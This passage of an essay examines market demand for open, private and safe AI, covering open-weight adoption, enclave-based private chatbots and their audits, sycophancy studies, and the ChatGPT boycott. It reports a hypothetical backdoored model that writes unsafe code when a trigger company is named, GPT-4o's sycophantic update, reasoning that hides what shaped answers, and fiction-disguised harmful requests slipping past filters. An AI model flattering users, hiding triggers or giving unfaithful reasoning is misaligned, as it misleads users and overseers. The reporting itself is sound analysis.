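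Companies' choices are better evidence. A buyer who mainly wanted to inspect a model would favour the developers that disclose the most. Wan and colleagues' transparency index put IBM far ahead of DeepSeek and Alibaba, yet many companies adopted the other two developers' models. IBM's models aren't among the ten most used on OpenRouter, and at Databricks the only open-weight developers large enough to be listed by name are DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu, all Chinese.

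The popular developers that published their weights disclosed slightly less overall than companies that mostly didn't. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 30 on the index. The overall average was about 40, but without those three and the two unusually transparent open developers, IBM and AI21 Labs, the remaining eight companies averaged about 34. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that developers of the most capable models disclose the least, and that they increasingly withhold their training code and the size of their datasets.

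The House report says that much of China's apparent progress came from copying the abilities of American models, which developers can do by training on a stronger model's answers. The gap in training data that Mozilla found in all sixteen of its open releases makes this disputed claim harder to check. Outside experts could look for those answers in the full training data, but with only the weights they have to rely on indirect clues.

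The report also warns that Chinese models may behave in ways that "ordinary evaluations may not detect". Suppose a model writes safe code except when a request mentions a certain company. A tester could run the model a million times without typing that name. Access to the weights lets experts search thoroughly and study the model's internal workings as well as its answers, but someone still has to do that work. The chairmen want a national effort to build American models that companies can download and adapt, rather than closed ones.

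Closed models have an advantage with some buyers who care about outside checks. Mozilla notes that they usually come with SOC 2 reports, in which an independent auditor examines how a company protects its customers' data, and with arrangements for handling American medical records. A company that runs an open-weight model must arrange all this itself. In Mozilla's survey, 26% of developers named security, privacy or compliance as a difficulty with open models. A SOC 2 report doesn't cover how a model was trained or whether the model is safe, but it satisfies purchasing departments that ask for one.

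This may help explain why many developers use open models without putting them into live products. Mozilla found that 79% of developers use open models, 71% use closed ones, and half use both. But 51% had put open models into production, compared with 63% for closed ones. Larger companies did little better than small ones with open models, so a bigger budget doesn't seem to solve the problem. Mozilla blames a lack of mature tools and support.

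### Models that publish everything

Fully open models such as Olmo and Apertus are the clearest test of whether users want AI they can inspect. Both were outside OpenRouter's top ten in early December 2026. The tenth-place model handled 3.72 trillion tokens that week, so Olmo and Apertus each had less than about 2% of the marketplace, and probably far less. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, in ninth place, was the closest to a fully open model on the list. Nvidia publishes much of the data and many of the methods behind its Nemotron models, and the listed version was free.

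This is only weak evidence that companies don't value full openness. Ai2 and the Swiss institutions behind Apertus have far less computing power than DeepSeek or Alibaba, and their models are weaker, so buyers may be rejecting the models because of their quality. Researchers who study how training data affects a model are also more likely to download Olmo than to pay for it by the token, and OpenRouter can't count those downloads.

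A fairer test would compare two models of equal quality and price, one with published training data and one without, but nobody has run it. The low use of Olmo and Apertus still suggests that few companies will accept much worse answers to be able to inspect the training data. I suspect that many would choose the model with published data if they gave up nothing by doing so, as most iPhone owners refuse tracking when they lose nothing by refusing.

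Buyers who chose open-weight models for their low price also got a modest degree of auditability, whether or not they wanted it. Researchers can download the models that now handle most of OpenRouter's traffic and test them without the developer's permission, which they can't do with Claude or GPT. Buyers will keep getting that auditability only as long as developers have reasons to publish their weights.

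### Why chatbot users haven't followed

More than a billion people use closed assistants such as ChatGPT. Generative AI reached nearly 53% of the population within three years, according to Stanford HAI. Closed models dominate everyday chatbot use, according to Business Standard's (2026) account of Mozilla's findings. Companies are moving to open weights, but there is no visible sign of a similar move among these users.

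Individual users have much less to gain from cheaper tokens than companies do. Most use a chatbot free or pay a fixed monthly fee, so a lower price per token saves them nothing. Someone who paid by the token and sent 50 messages a day, at the average human request of 3,500 tokens, would use about 5 million tokens a month. That would cost about $2 at the $0.41 per million that human users paid on OpenRouter in November. A company with a $100,000 bill can assign an engineer to look for a cheaper model, but hardly anyone would spend an evening looking for one to save $2 a month.

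The other advantages of open weights matter just as little to individuals, who have no product to customise and would need expensive hardware to run a strong model at home. People who want to keep their conversations private have a reason to make the effort, but the results on search engines and tracking settings suggest that few will look for a way to do it.

Many consumers use open-weight models because a company has chosen one for them. Airbnb's guests may be talking to Qwen without having heard of it. In July 2026, DeepSeek's share of the tokens that personal-assistant apps sent through Vercel more than tripled, while Google's fell by more than half, according to Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls*. The apps' developers could make that switch within a month, and their users didn't have to do anything.

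As with WhatsApp's encryption, a decision by the supplier had more effect than millions of users choosing individually could have. But users of these apps still have to trust the developer and the host it picks, whereas encryption protects WhatsApp's users from the company that carries their messages.

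## AI assistants built so that the provider cannot read the conversation

A chatbot has to process the text of a question to answer it, whereas WhatsApp can deliver messages it cannot read. The strongest models need more computing power than a phone has, so questions normally reach the provider's servers in readable form. An employee could look at them there, and a court could demand them. According to *Mind the Trust Gap* (Biderman, Narayan and Ré, 2025), existing privacy techniques mostly made answers worse or were several orders of magnitude slower.

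Some companies now seal off part of the server, so that the model can process a conversation but the company's staff can't read it. Moxie Marlinspike, who founded Signal, offers this in a separate chatbot called Confer. Apple, Google and Meta have built similar systems into phones and apps that people already have.

### How a phone checks a server

A trusted execution environment, or enclave, is a sealed part of a server. The processor encrypts the enclave's memory and blocks the rest of the machine and its administrators from accessing it. WhatsApp's system, Private Processing, uses processors from AMD and graphics chips from Nvidia.

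Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025), last updated in October 2026, describes how a phone connects to it. Before Meta uses a new version of the software, it computes a fingerprint of each component and sends the fingerprints to Cloudflare. Cloudflare signs them and adds them to a log from which nobody is supposed to delete anything. Suppose Ana then asks Meta's assistant about a lump on her neck:

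1. Her phone contacts Meta through a relay that belongs to another company. The relay sees her internet address but not her question, and Meta sees an encrypted request but not her address.
2. The phone sends a random number to an enclave.
3. The enclave creates a new pair of keys. Its processor signs a report containing the random number, a fingerprint of the new public key and a fingerprint of the software that the enclave started with.
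4. The phone checks the signature against an AMD key stored in the WhatsApp app. It also checks that the random number is the one it sent and that Cloudflare has signed the software's fingerprints. If any check fails, the phone doesn't send the question.
5. If they all succeed, the phone encrypts the question so that only that enclave can read it. The model answers, the enclave encrypts the answer, and it keeps no copy of either.

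The signed report is the remote attestation. It includes the public key's fingerprint so that an attacker can't show Ana a genuine report and then give her a different key. The enclave keeps nothing, so her phone has to resend the earlier conversation with each new question.

The relay makes it hard for an attacker to single Ana out. If an attacker has secretly taken over one enclave in 1,000, her next conversation has a 0.1% chance of going there. Over 1,000 conversations, the chance that at least one goes there is 63% (1 − 0.999^1000), but the attacker still wouldn't know it was hers unless the text identified her. To be fairly sure of reading her next conversation, the attacker would have to take over most of the enclaves. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, which describes a similar system, makes resistance to this kind of targeting a design requirement.

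### What the auditors found

Attestation establishes which software an enclave is running, but someone still has to check whether that software protects the user. The security firm Trail of Bits spent 12 weeks examining WhatsApp's system before its launch. The firm's report, *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025), lists 28 problems, eight of them rated high severity.

Several of the flaws would have let an attacker read messages while the phone's checks still succeeded. *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) explains that the enclave loaded some of its settings after the processor had taken the fingerprint. A dishonest Meta employee could have used those settings to start a program that copied every message. The original design also had no random number in the report, so an attacker who broke into one enclave once could have kept its report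 and keys and used them indefinitely to pass off a fake server as a real one.

Meta fixed 16 of the problems fully and four partly before the launch, and chose not to fix eight minor ones. NCC Group (2025), another security firm, spent 115 person-days reviewing WhatsApp's message summaries, the first feature to use the system. These audits are good evidence that Meta's claims have substance. They also show that attestation gives little assurance without audits, since Ana's phone would have accepted the flawed version.

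Outside researchers can check some services more easily than others. Willison (2024) quotes Apple's promise to publish the software image of every version it uses, and to make its devices send data only to servers running that published software. Confer publishes an image of its server software that anyone can rebuild from the code and compare with the log. Meta gives its programs only to "eligible researchers", and Trail of Bits found that outsiders could not yet fully rebuild Meta's images. These limits matter because a fingerprint is useful only if someone can match it to code they have read.

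### What users still have to trust

An enclave protects better against someone who controls the server's software than against someone with tools and physical access to the machine. An analysis by the ACLU, the American civil-liberties group, describes how a government might force Meta to extract a secret key from one of its servers. Whoever held that key could make an ordinary computer look like an enclave, and WhatsApp would send people's questions to it. In an attack called TEE.fail, researchers extracted such keys from real processors with a device placed between the processor and its memory. The system is supposed to keep out the company that owns the data centre, but that company is best placed to carry out such an attack.

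Meta has responded by limiting which individual processors the phone will trust and recording those processors in the public log. Meta acknowledges other gaps in its white paper, including the Nvidia chips' unencrypted memory.

Users also have to trust that Meta and the relay company don't combine what they know. They depend on WhatsApp's closed app as well, because it performs all the checks. By Meta's description, the log is a simple list that Cloudflare maintains, which makes it less robust than the tree of fingerprints in WhatsApp's key directory.

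Web searches leave the enclave. If the model needs recent information, it writes a search query and sends it in readable form to Meta, which passes it to a search engine. Meta doesn't attach the user's identity and allows up to five queries per question, of at most 100 characters each. Users can see the queries afterwards or turn searching off. But the queries for one question can total 500 characters, and a query that includes someone's name or rare illness may identify them.

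### Private answers can still be bad answers

Attestation doesn't show whether the model is honest or safe. Meta keeps private both the model and its system prompt, the instructions the model receives before every conversation. The log contains fingerprints of both, so Meta can't secretly give one user a different version, but outsiders can't tell whether the instructions given to everyone favour Meta's products.

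Open weights would solve part of this problem. Tinfoil (2026), a company that runs AI models in enclaves, publishes a fingerprint of a model's downloadable weights and includes it in the attestation. Users can then confirm which public model is answering them, and researchers can test their own copy of it. As far as observers could tell, Confer also used an open model at launch, but heise online's *Confer* found no definite answer about which one.

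Privacy also makes misuse harder to detect. In *The Day the Provider Stopped Reading Your Chats* (2026), the law professors Theodore Christakis and Peter Swire explain that the model and Meta's safety filters can block a dangerous request inside the enclave. The filters miss the same tricks there as elsewhere, such as a harmful request disguised as fiction. With an ordinary chatbot, an employee might notice the conversation later and warn the police, but Meta's staff see a conversation in the enclave only if a user reports it.

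Christakis and Swire add that this design may protect the company. Plaintiffs in recent lawsuits over suicides and violence argue that chatbot makers knew, or should have known, about the danger. A company that can't read conversations knows less that a court could hold against it, though plaintiffs could still argue that it should have designed the product differently. AI companies may therefore have a reason to offer sealed conversations even if few customers ask for them, though they would lose material for training and advertising.

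### Services that people have to look for

Several private assistants are available, but users have to seek them out. They protect conversations in different ways, and only some let anyone verify the protection. The prices below date from 2025 and early 2026.

| Service | Who could read a question while the model answers it | What supports the privacy claim | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duck.ai | DuckDuckGo and the company that hosts the model | A privacy policy and contracts | Free, or $9.99 a month for stronger models |
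| Lumo | Proton | A privacy policy and published app code | Free, or $12.99 a month |
| Confer | Nobody, if the enclave works | Attestation and rebuildable server software | Free for 20 messages a day, or $35 a month |
| A model on one's own computer | Nobody else | The owner can disconnect the internet | The cost of the computer |

DuckDuckGo's Duck.ai passes questions to models from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic without revealing the user's IP address. Its contracts forbid those companies from training on the conversations. The companies still receive the text, so a question that mentions the user's name and employer isn't anonymous.

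Lumo comes from Proton, a Swiss company best known for encrypted email. It stores past conversations so that only the user can open them, and Proton says it keeps no logs. But at Lumo's launch in July 2025, Proton's servers had to decrypt each question to answer it, and users had no attestation to check. Proton may well do what it says, but its promise is still a credence attribute, whereas an expert can test much of Confer's.

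Running a model at home requires the least trust but the most equipment. A model with 8 billion parameters, compressed to half a byte per parameter, needs about 4 gigabytes of memory, so a good laptop can run it. Moonshot's Kimi K2, released in 2025, has a trillion parameters and would need 500 gigabytes at the same compression, or at least seven of the 80-gigabyte Nvidia chips that WhatsApp uses. People who want complete privacy therefore usually have to accept a much weaker model.

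Confer avoids that problem by running the model on a large server, but it costs $15 a month more than the standard $20 ChatGPT subscription. The invented user from the first section, who valued guaranteed privacy at $10 a month, wouldn't pay the difference even if an audit removed every doubt. Signing in is also less convenient. *Moxie Marlinspike has a privacy-conscious alternative to ChatGPT* says that Confer's login system works best on phones and recent Macs, and that people on Windows or Linux need a password manager. In the same article, Marlinspike calls chatbots "a form of technology that actively invites confession", which is a good reason to want such a service.

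Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Signal's founder is building a private chatbot* points out that only people with the know-how can check Confer's code, which is also true of other auditable products. In the Privacy Guides forum thread *Signal creator Moxie Marlinspike wants to do for AI what he did*, one member wrote that Confer wasn't open source but that Marlinspike had a great reputation for trust. According to heise online, however, the source code was already public on GitHub. One comment proves little, but if someone on a privacy forum judges the service by its founder, most customers probably will too.

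### Private AI in products people already have

Apple's Private Cloud Compute, in use since October 2024, requires the least effort from users. An iPhone handles simple AI requests itself and sends harder ones to Apple's sealed servers. The owner doesn't have to choose a private mode or know that one exists. Apple said in January 2026 that the models for its new Siri, based on Google's Gemini, would also run on Apple devices and Private Cloud Compute.

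The new Siri arrived with iOS 27 in September 2026. Viticci (2026), in *iOS and iPadOS 27*, judged its models far behind the best and couldn't see it replacing ChatGPT for anything beyond a simple question, but he still called it "a breath of fresh air". Siri is already on the phone, can use the data stored there about its owner's life, and can act within other apps.

Siri's position suggests that a private assistant doesn't have to match ChatGPT at every task to be useful. But if people use Siri to set reminders and ChatGPT to talk about a divorce, the private system will protect the least sensitive conversations.

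Google announced Private AI Compute in November 2025. It also uses sealed hardware and attestation. It first served a few features of Pixel phones, such as summaries of voice recordings. Conversations in the main Gemini app did not go through it at launch, so most of the sensitive information people gave Google's AI was outside the sealed system.

Meta has gone further with chatbot conversations, but users have to choose the private version. It introduced Private Processing in April 2025 as "an optional capability" for tasks such as summarising messages (Meta, *Building Private Processing for AI tools on WhatsApp*, 2025). In May 2026 it extended the system to whole conversations with its assistant, under the name Incognito Chat. WABetaInfo's *Mark Zuckerberg announces Incognito Chat with Meta AI on WhatsApp* reported that some users received it first and others would get it over the following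 weeks.

Incognito Chat accepted only text at launch and couldn't create images. It also forgets each conversation when the user leaves, which is an advantage for someone asking a single embarrassing question but a loss for someone who wants an assistant to remember months of medical history. Christakis and Swire think that a phone might eventually store such memories itself.

The nearest equivalent in ChatGPT is a temporary chat, which doesn't appear in the user's history. OpenAI still receives the readable text and, according to Christakis and Swire, may keep it for up to 30 days. The two modes look much the same on screen, so users could easily conclude they are equally private.

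Reliable usage figures for these services are hard to find. Potential reach is a poor substitute, but it shows the advantage of building privacy into a popular app. If one in 1,000 of WhatsApp's three billion users tried Incognito Chat, that would be three million people. To reach as many, Confer would have to persuade each of them to open an account.

### Confer's agreement with Meta

Marlinspike evidently sees that advantage. In 2026 he announced that he would help Meta build Confer's privacy technology into Meta AI, while Confer remained independent. In *Moxie Marlinspike, of Signal fame, announces partnership with Meta*, Muffett quotes him recalling the work on encrypting WhatsApp ten years earlier: "Now we’re going to do the same thing again, for AI chat."

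Incognito Chat isn't automatic yet, as WhatsApp's encryption was. People must start one themselves, and Meta can still read ordinary conversations with its assistant. Meta's *Introducing a Completely Private Way to Chat With AI* (2026) credits Private Processing, which Meta announced before Confer's launch, and doesn't mention Confer. The launch of Incognito Chat therefore isn't evidence that Meta has adopted Marlinspike's technology.

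Incognito Chat currently has more in common with Instagram's optional encryption. Meta cited low use when it removed that encryption, five days before announcing Incognito Chat. Three million users would be a great success for Confer but only 0.1% of WhatsApp's users, so Meta could cite low use again to remove Incognito Chat.

Making the private mode the default would also be a harder decision than it was in 2016, because Incognito Chat currently lacks memory and images. Some users would be annoyed to lose what their assistant had stored about them. Meta could avoid most of this problem by keeping the memory on the phone, or by using the sealed system for everything it can already do and asking users' permission before a conversation leaves it.

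### Which assistant the phone opens

iPhone owners have little choice over which assistant is built into the phone. The Siri app in iOS 27 opens with Siri, and users can quickly switch to ChatGPT, as Mendes (2026), in *Siri AI app lets users easily switch between Siri and ChatGPT*, found in a test version. There had been rumours that Apple would add other chatbots, but Pritchard (2026), in *WWDC 2026 was Apple's AI renaissance*, noted that Apple left them out of its presentation in June.

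Apple seems to have prepared to give Siri users more choice of AI models. In September a programmer known as pdfu found hidden code in iOS 27 that would let Claude work with Siri in the same way as ChatGPT, according to MacRumors' *Apple's Siri AI Can Be Swapped Out for Claude, ChatGPT, Code Shows* (2026). TechSpot's *A hidden feature suggests Apple might let you replace Siri* (2026) describes a settings page for choosing the model behind Siri's writing and image tools. Apple may never release these features. Regulation has given iPhone owners more choice in Japan, where they have been able to make the side button open another company's voice assistant since a law on smartphone competition took full effect in December 2025.

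Android owners can change the default assistant in the settings, but many phones come with Gemini. A Google executive testified in 2025 that the company was paying Samsung every month to install it. The American court that ruled on Google's search contracts also barred exclusive deals for Gemini and limited default contracts for AI apps to one year. Google is still allowed to pay for default placement, so a small company like Proton would have to outbid it every year.

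In the EU, the Digital Markets Act can require a choice screen for virtual assistants, as it does for browsers. The rule applies only to assistants that the European Commission has designated, and the Commission had designated none by the start of 2026. That January, it began proceedings to specify how Google must give rival AI services access to the Android features that Gemini uses. Britain plans to include AI assistants on its search choice screen.

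These measures are meant to increase competition, which could reduce privacy in some cases. When Siri passes a question to ChatGPT, the question leaves Apple's sealed servers and goes to OpenAI, which can read it. An iPhone owner who replaced Siri with a better assistant might therefore give up verifiable privacy without noticing. Regulators could prevent this by requiring phones to show which assistants use attestation, or by allowing only those assistants on the list. Confer, which few people have heard of, could then benefit from a choice screen.

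## Whether chatbot users reward safer behaviour

Only an expert can check what software a server runs, but everyone who uses a chatbot sees how it behaves, and many hear about its maker's conduct. If users left companies over bad conduct, those companies would have a reason to improve even without an audit. OpenAI's customers have reacted strongly to its conduct at least twice. In 2025 they argued with the company over a model that flattered them, and in early 2026 many Americans deleted ChatGPT after OpenAI agreed to work with the US military.

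### The flattering model that users wanted back

Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to agree with its users or praise them more than it should. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, much more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version also fuelled users' anger and urged them to act on impulse. Users complained, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

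*OpenAI rolls back sycophantic GPT-4o update* describes how the update did well in limited A/B tests before OpenAI withdrew it. In these tests, a company gives two versions to different users and compares their reactions. Expert testers had noticed that the model "felt slightly off", but OpenAI gave their doubts too little weight. It had also relied too heavily on users' thumbs-up ratings in training (The Decoder, 2025). Each rating covers one answer, so the ratings can miss a user who enjoys every compliment but decides after a week that the praise is worthless because the chatbot praises everything.

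*User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026), a study of what users wrote about ChatGPT's flattery, found serious concern in about 9.5% of the discussions. Some users no longer knew which answers to believe. Others valued the validation and treated the chatbot as an affordable therapist.

In August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, and this time users protested. According to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*, the company restored GPT-4o within 24 hours because so many paying customers asked for it. The April update stayed withdrawn, so the restored model still flattered users, but less than the April version had. OpenAI (2026) explained that some subscribers had needed more time to move their creative work and preferred GPT-4o's warmth.

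OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, though developers could still use it in their own programs. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) reports the company's reason, that only 0.1% of users still chose it on a given day. That figure understates the model's popularity, because only paying customers could choose it. 9to5Mac reports that ChatGPT had 900 million weekly users and 50 million subscribers at about that time. If the 0.1% refers to weekly users, it means 900,000 people, or 1.8% of subscribers. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that some cared enough to build their own versions.

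The protests are weak evidence of what most users want, since a small group of subscribers can attract a lot of attention. They also don't show that people wanted to be misled, because GPT-4o combined a friendly tone with bad advice, and users may have missed only the tone.

### Experiments on flattery

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measures how common AI flattery is and how it affects people. The researchers collected 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. Other readers had decided that the writer was in the wrong in every case, but eleven leading AI models took the writer's side 51% of the time on average.

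The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two, people imagined being in one of these disputes and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of what they had done. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either a flattering or a critical chatbot for eight rounds. Those who talked to the flattering one rated themselves 25% more in the right than those who talked to the critical one, and were 10% less willing to apologise or make amends. The effects were larger in the imagined disputes.

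Even so, people in the live chats rated the flattering chatbot's answers 9% higher in quality, trusted it more and said they were 13% more likely to use it again. Many described it as objective or fair. The honesty of advice about a quarrel is close to a credence attribute, because the person asking has usually told only one side and has no neutral account to compare the answer with.

However, the researchers compared the approving chatbot with a harsh one, which they had told to treat people's behaviour as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", whatever those people had done. It is hardly surprising that people preferred the approving chatbot. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral version.

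In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 500 people talked to a flattering chatbot, a neutral one and a challenging one, without labels and in random order. They then picked the one they would most like to continue with. The flattering chatbot got 54.6% of the votes, compared with the third expected if all three were equally popular. People who chose it tended to say that it understood them best, while those who chose the challenging one more often said it gave the most objective advice.

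A third experiment found a limit to this preference. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) asked 1,500 people to make decisions such as how to invest money or how much to share with a stranger. Some consulted an ordinary chatbot, which already offered 63% more arguments for the user's first inclination than against it. Others consulted a version instructed to flatter more.

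| Experiment | What people compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues, live chats | Approval and condemnation | 13% higher intention to reuse the approving chatbot |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | Flattering, neutral and challenging chatbots | 54.6% chose the flattering one |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | Ordinary and extra flattery | 1.5 points fewer wanted the extra-flattering chatbot again |

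The last effect is small and only borderline significant, but some participants received the chatbot they asked for, so their answers had consequences, whereas Cheng and colleagues measured only intentions. The results are compatible if people like some flattery but tire of too much, or if they want more sympathy about a quarrel than about an investment.

Conlon and Schwardmann also tested 102 other models from 17 companies. All of them leaned towards the user's view, but the newer ones leaned no further than those from 2024. Companies may already have found the amount of flattery users like best. If so, competition won't make chatbots increasingly sycophantic or much more candid.

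Participants in the same experiment didn't know which model they had used, but were 5.6 percentage points more likely to want to use GPT-5.2 again than GPT-4o. The subscribers who fought for GPT-4o were therefore probably unusual, or had grown attached to it over months, which a short experiment can't reproduce.

### ChatGPT and the Pentagon

In a February 2026 dispute with the US Defense Department, Anthropic, which makes Claude, refused terms that lacked safeguards against mass surveillance and autonomous weapons (IBTimes UK, *OpenAI's Department of Defense Partnership Backfires*). On 27 February OpenAI announced its own agreement, which would in effect replace Claude with ChatGPT on classified systems, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Anthropic’s Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott*, put the contract's value at up to $200 million.

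Users reacted immediately. The figures below are from Lee (2026), *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War*, published by the app-data firm Sensor Tower.

| Measure in the United States | Change |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT uninstalls, 28 February | +295% from the day before |
| ChatGPT one-star reviews, 28 February | +775% from the day before |
| ChatGPT downloads, 28 February | −13% from the day before |
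| Claude downloads, 28 February | +51% from the day before |
| ChatGPT daily users, 1 March | −2% from the previous week |

The bottom row is the best guide to how many people stopped using ChatGPT, although the headlines used the top two. A 295% increase means that about four times as many people deleted the app as on the day before, but they could still be a tiny share of its users. Daily use fell by 13% that Saturday, but many people use ChatGPT for work and would have used it less at the weekend anyway.

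ChatGPT's mobile audience was also 60 times as large as Claude's. As with Firefox after the EU's browser screens, Claude could therefore grow a lot by gaining a small share of the leader's users. If 1% of ChatGPT's users had moved to Claude, Claude's audience would have grown by 60%.

### Whether the shift lasted

Signal's surge in January 2021 showed that download figures are a poor measure of lasting use. Claude's lead over ChatGPT in daily downloads was even shorter, lasting only from 1 to 5 March, according to Sensor Tower's *State of AI 2026*. ChatGPT then led every day until the report came out in June, though by less than before. Uninstalls of ChatGPT took longer to subside, peaking in the week of 9 March at about three times their average.

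Claude's share of the American market rose from 4.4% in May 2025 to nearly 14% a year later. ChatGPT's worldwide share fell from above half at the start of 2026 to 46.4% by the end of May, according to *ChatGPT Reportedly Has Less Than Half of the AI Assistant Market* (Pearl, 2026).

| 2026 | ChatGPT | Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly users, as reported in June | Over 1.1 billion | 245 million |
| Share of users, end of May | 46.4% | 10.3% |
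| Website visits in October | About 6 billion | 1.25 billion |
| Change in website visits from September | +2% | +24% |

The monthly user figures and Claude's 10.3% come from *ChatGPT’s market share slips below 50% for first time* (2026). The visit figures are Similarweb estimates reported in 凤凰网's *Claude 10月网站访问量12.53亿次创历史新高* (2026).

ChatGPT looks far more dominant in Graphite's count of sessions than in Sensor Tower's count of users. It had more than 81% of the sessions on six chatbots in September, according to EconoTimes' *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (2026). Someone who opens ChatGPT nine times a day and Claude once counts as one user of each, but ChatGPT gets 90% of their sessions. Many people who tried Claude in 2026 probably kept ChatGPT and used it more than Claude.

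Claude's retention rate is the best evidence that newcomers stayed. Rijo (2026) reports in *Claude gains 540% in visits with 0.46% from paid traffic, Similarweb finds* that 45% of new users of Claude's website were still using it after six months, up from 25%. The figure was published in September, so these users must have joined by March. They may include people who came because of the dispute, but they would also include many who came for other reasons.

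ChatGPT had no lasting decline in use. It passed a billion monthly users in May, and its website had more visits in October than in any month of the previous year. Claude's visits were roughly flat from May to September, then jumped in October, but the February dispute is unlikely to have caused growth eight months later. The boycott probably brought Claude some lasting customers, but these figures show little harm to OpenAI.

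### Safety, politics or a better product

Claude was becoming more popular before the dispute. It ranked 124th in the American App Store on 28 January and entered the top ten on 13 February, after Super Bowl advertisements about OpenAI's decision to put ads in ChatGPT. EMARKETER's *Gemini gains ground on ChatGPT with 25% US DAU share* credits that campaign with an 11% rise in Claude's daily users. By 22 February Claude had fallen out of the top 20, and six days later it was first. The first jump had nothing to do with safety, but the timing leaves little doubt that the dispute caused the second.

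Claude had also become a better product for many people. It had a strong reputation for work tasks, and Anthropic had recently released a tool for importing memories from other chatbots, which made switching easier just as many people were thinking of leaving ChatGPT. These improvements may explain much of why newcomers stayed, whatever their reason for joining.

Those who did react to the dispute may have had different motives. Some presumably feared surveillance or autonomous weapons, which are safety concerns. Others may have wanted to punish a company for helping the Trump administration. Claude also became the top free iPhone app in six other countries, including Germany and Canada, according to Samaa TV (2026), so the reaction was not purely American, though people abroad can dislike the American government too. Gemini's American downloads also rose by 9%, but Google had its own Pentagon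 contract, so people who switched to Gemini over military work gained little.

Political motives make the effect hard to repeat. In an Ipsos poll cited by EMARKETER, 56% of US consumers wanted brands to stay neutral on political issues. A company that takes a stand may therefore gain some customers and lose others, and a safety measure with no political opponent may go unnoticed.

Unlike most safety work, the dispute could be understood from a headline, and Anthropic's refusal was expensive, which made it more believable than a promise. Fortune (2026) reported in June that the department had moved at least two-thirds of its AI work off Anthropic's models. A federal court ruled in August that the department had unlawfully retaliated against the company, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026). But the refusal didn't show users whether Claude flatters them or helps criminals.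 If Anthropic had spent the same amount on testing its models, few people would have changed apps because of it.

### Why worried people use more AI

In an AP-NORC poll published in October 2026, 64% of US adults said AI was developing too fast, and 8% said too slowly. Meanwhile, Sensor Tower (2026) projected that people worldwide would spend 36 billion hours on generative AI apps in the first half of 2026, up from 17.2 billion a year earlier.

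The worried people and the heavy users are partly different people. MediaPost's *Anthropic Files Draft IPO Registration* cites a forecast that 36.6% of American internet users would use ChatGPT in 2026. On these numbers alone, nearly all of those users could be among the 36% of adults who didn't say AI was moving too fast. The overlap between ChatGPT users and worried adults is surely large, but neither figure measures it.

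People can consistently use a chatbot and also vote for a law that would slow AI development. Suppose a chatbot saves an office worker $30 worth of time a month, and slower AI development would be worth $100 a month to them. If the worker quit, they would lose the $30, and ChatGPT would lose one of its 1.1 billion users, which wouldn't slow development. A law that slowed every company would leave the worker $70 a month better off, even if it also took the chatbot away.

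Customers also can't choose the speed of AI development when they choose a chatbot, since moving from ChatGPT to Claude supports a different company in the same race. The poll is reasonable evidence of public support for slowing AI down, but it predicts little about which assistant people will use.

### DeepSeek and visible reasoning

In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, in a free app that showed users all of that reasoning. OpenAI's comparable model, o1, showed only a summary. Within a week DeepSeek was the most downloaded free iPhone app in the United States.

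Many users enjoyed watching R1 work through a problem, but it was also free, performed about as well as a model that OpenAI charged for, and dominated the news. It's impossible to tell from the downloads which of these attracted people. OpenAI began displaying more of its own models' reasoning that February, apparently because it thought users wanted to see it. A proper test would let people use the same model with and without its reasoning displayed, then choose between them.

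DeepSeek's website still had about 328 million visits in October 2026, roughly 5% of ChatGPT's total. Its American users accepted less privacy in one respect, since the company's policy said it stored their data in China. As with Telegram in 2021, a product can attract people by seeming open while protecting them less in ways they don't see.

Visible reasoning can also omit what influenced a model's answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), researchers at Anthropic put hints about the answers into test questions and checked whether the models' reasoning mentioned using them. When a hint changed the answer, R1's reasoning mentioned using it only 39% of the time, and that of Anthropic's own Claude 3.7 Sonnet only 25%. Users who read the reasoning can catch some mistakes, such as a wrong assumption or an arithmetic error, but they can't tell what has been left out.

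## Whether competition for customers makes AI safer

Market demand can make AI safer only if customers can recognise a safer product and will pay for it. The extra sales must also be worth more to a company than what it loses by moving more slowly than its rivals. Economists have studied each of these conditions, mostly in markets unrelated to AI.

### When a promise is cheaper than the work

The market for lemons mentioned in the first section comes from George Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970). Buyers who can't tell good used cars from bad ones offer only what an average car is worth, so owners of the best cars won't sell. Without those cars, the average car for sale is worse, so buyers offer less and more owners decide not to sell.

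In Akerlof's example, buyers value every car at 50% more than its owner does, so every car should sell. Owners' valuations are spread evenly from 0 to 2. At a price p, owners offer only the cars they value at less than p, and the average one is worth p/2 to its owner. Buyers value that car at 1.5 × p/2, or 0.75p, which is less than the price, so nobody buys a car.

Claims about AI safety could lose their value in the same way. Suppose that safety work costs a company $3 a month per customer, and that customers would pay $5 extra a month for a model they knew to be safe. If 80% of the companies that advertise safety do the work, the claim is worth $4 to a customer, and careful companies cover their costs. If only half do it, the claim is worth $2.50. Careful companies then lose 50 cents per customer, while the others collect $2.50 without doing the work, and the claim becomes worthless once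 the careful companies give up.

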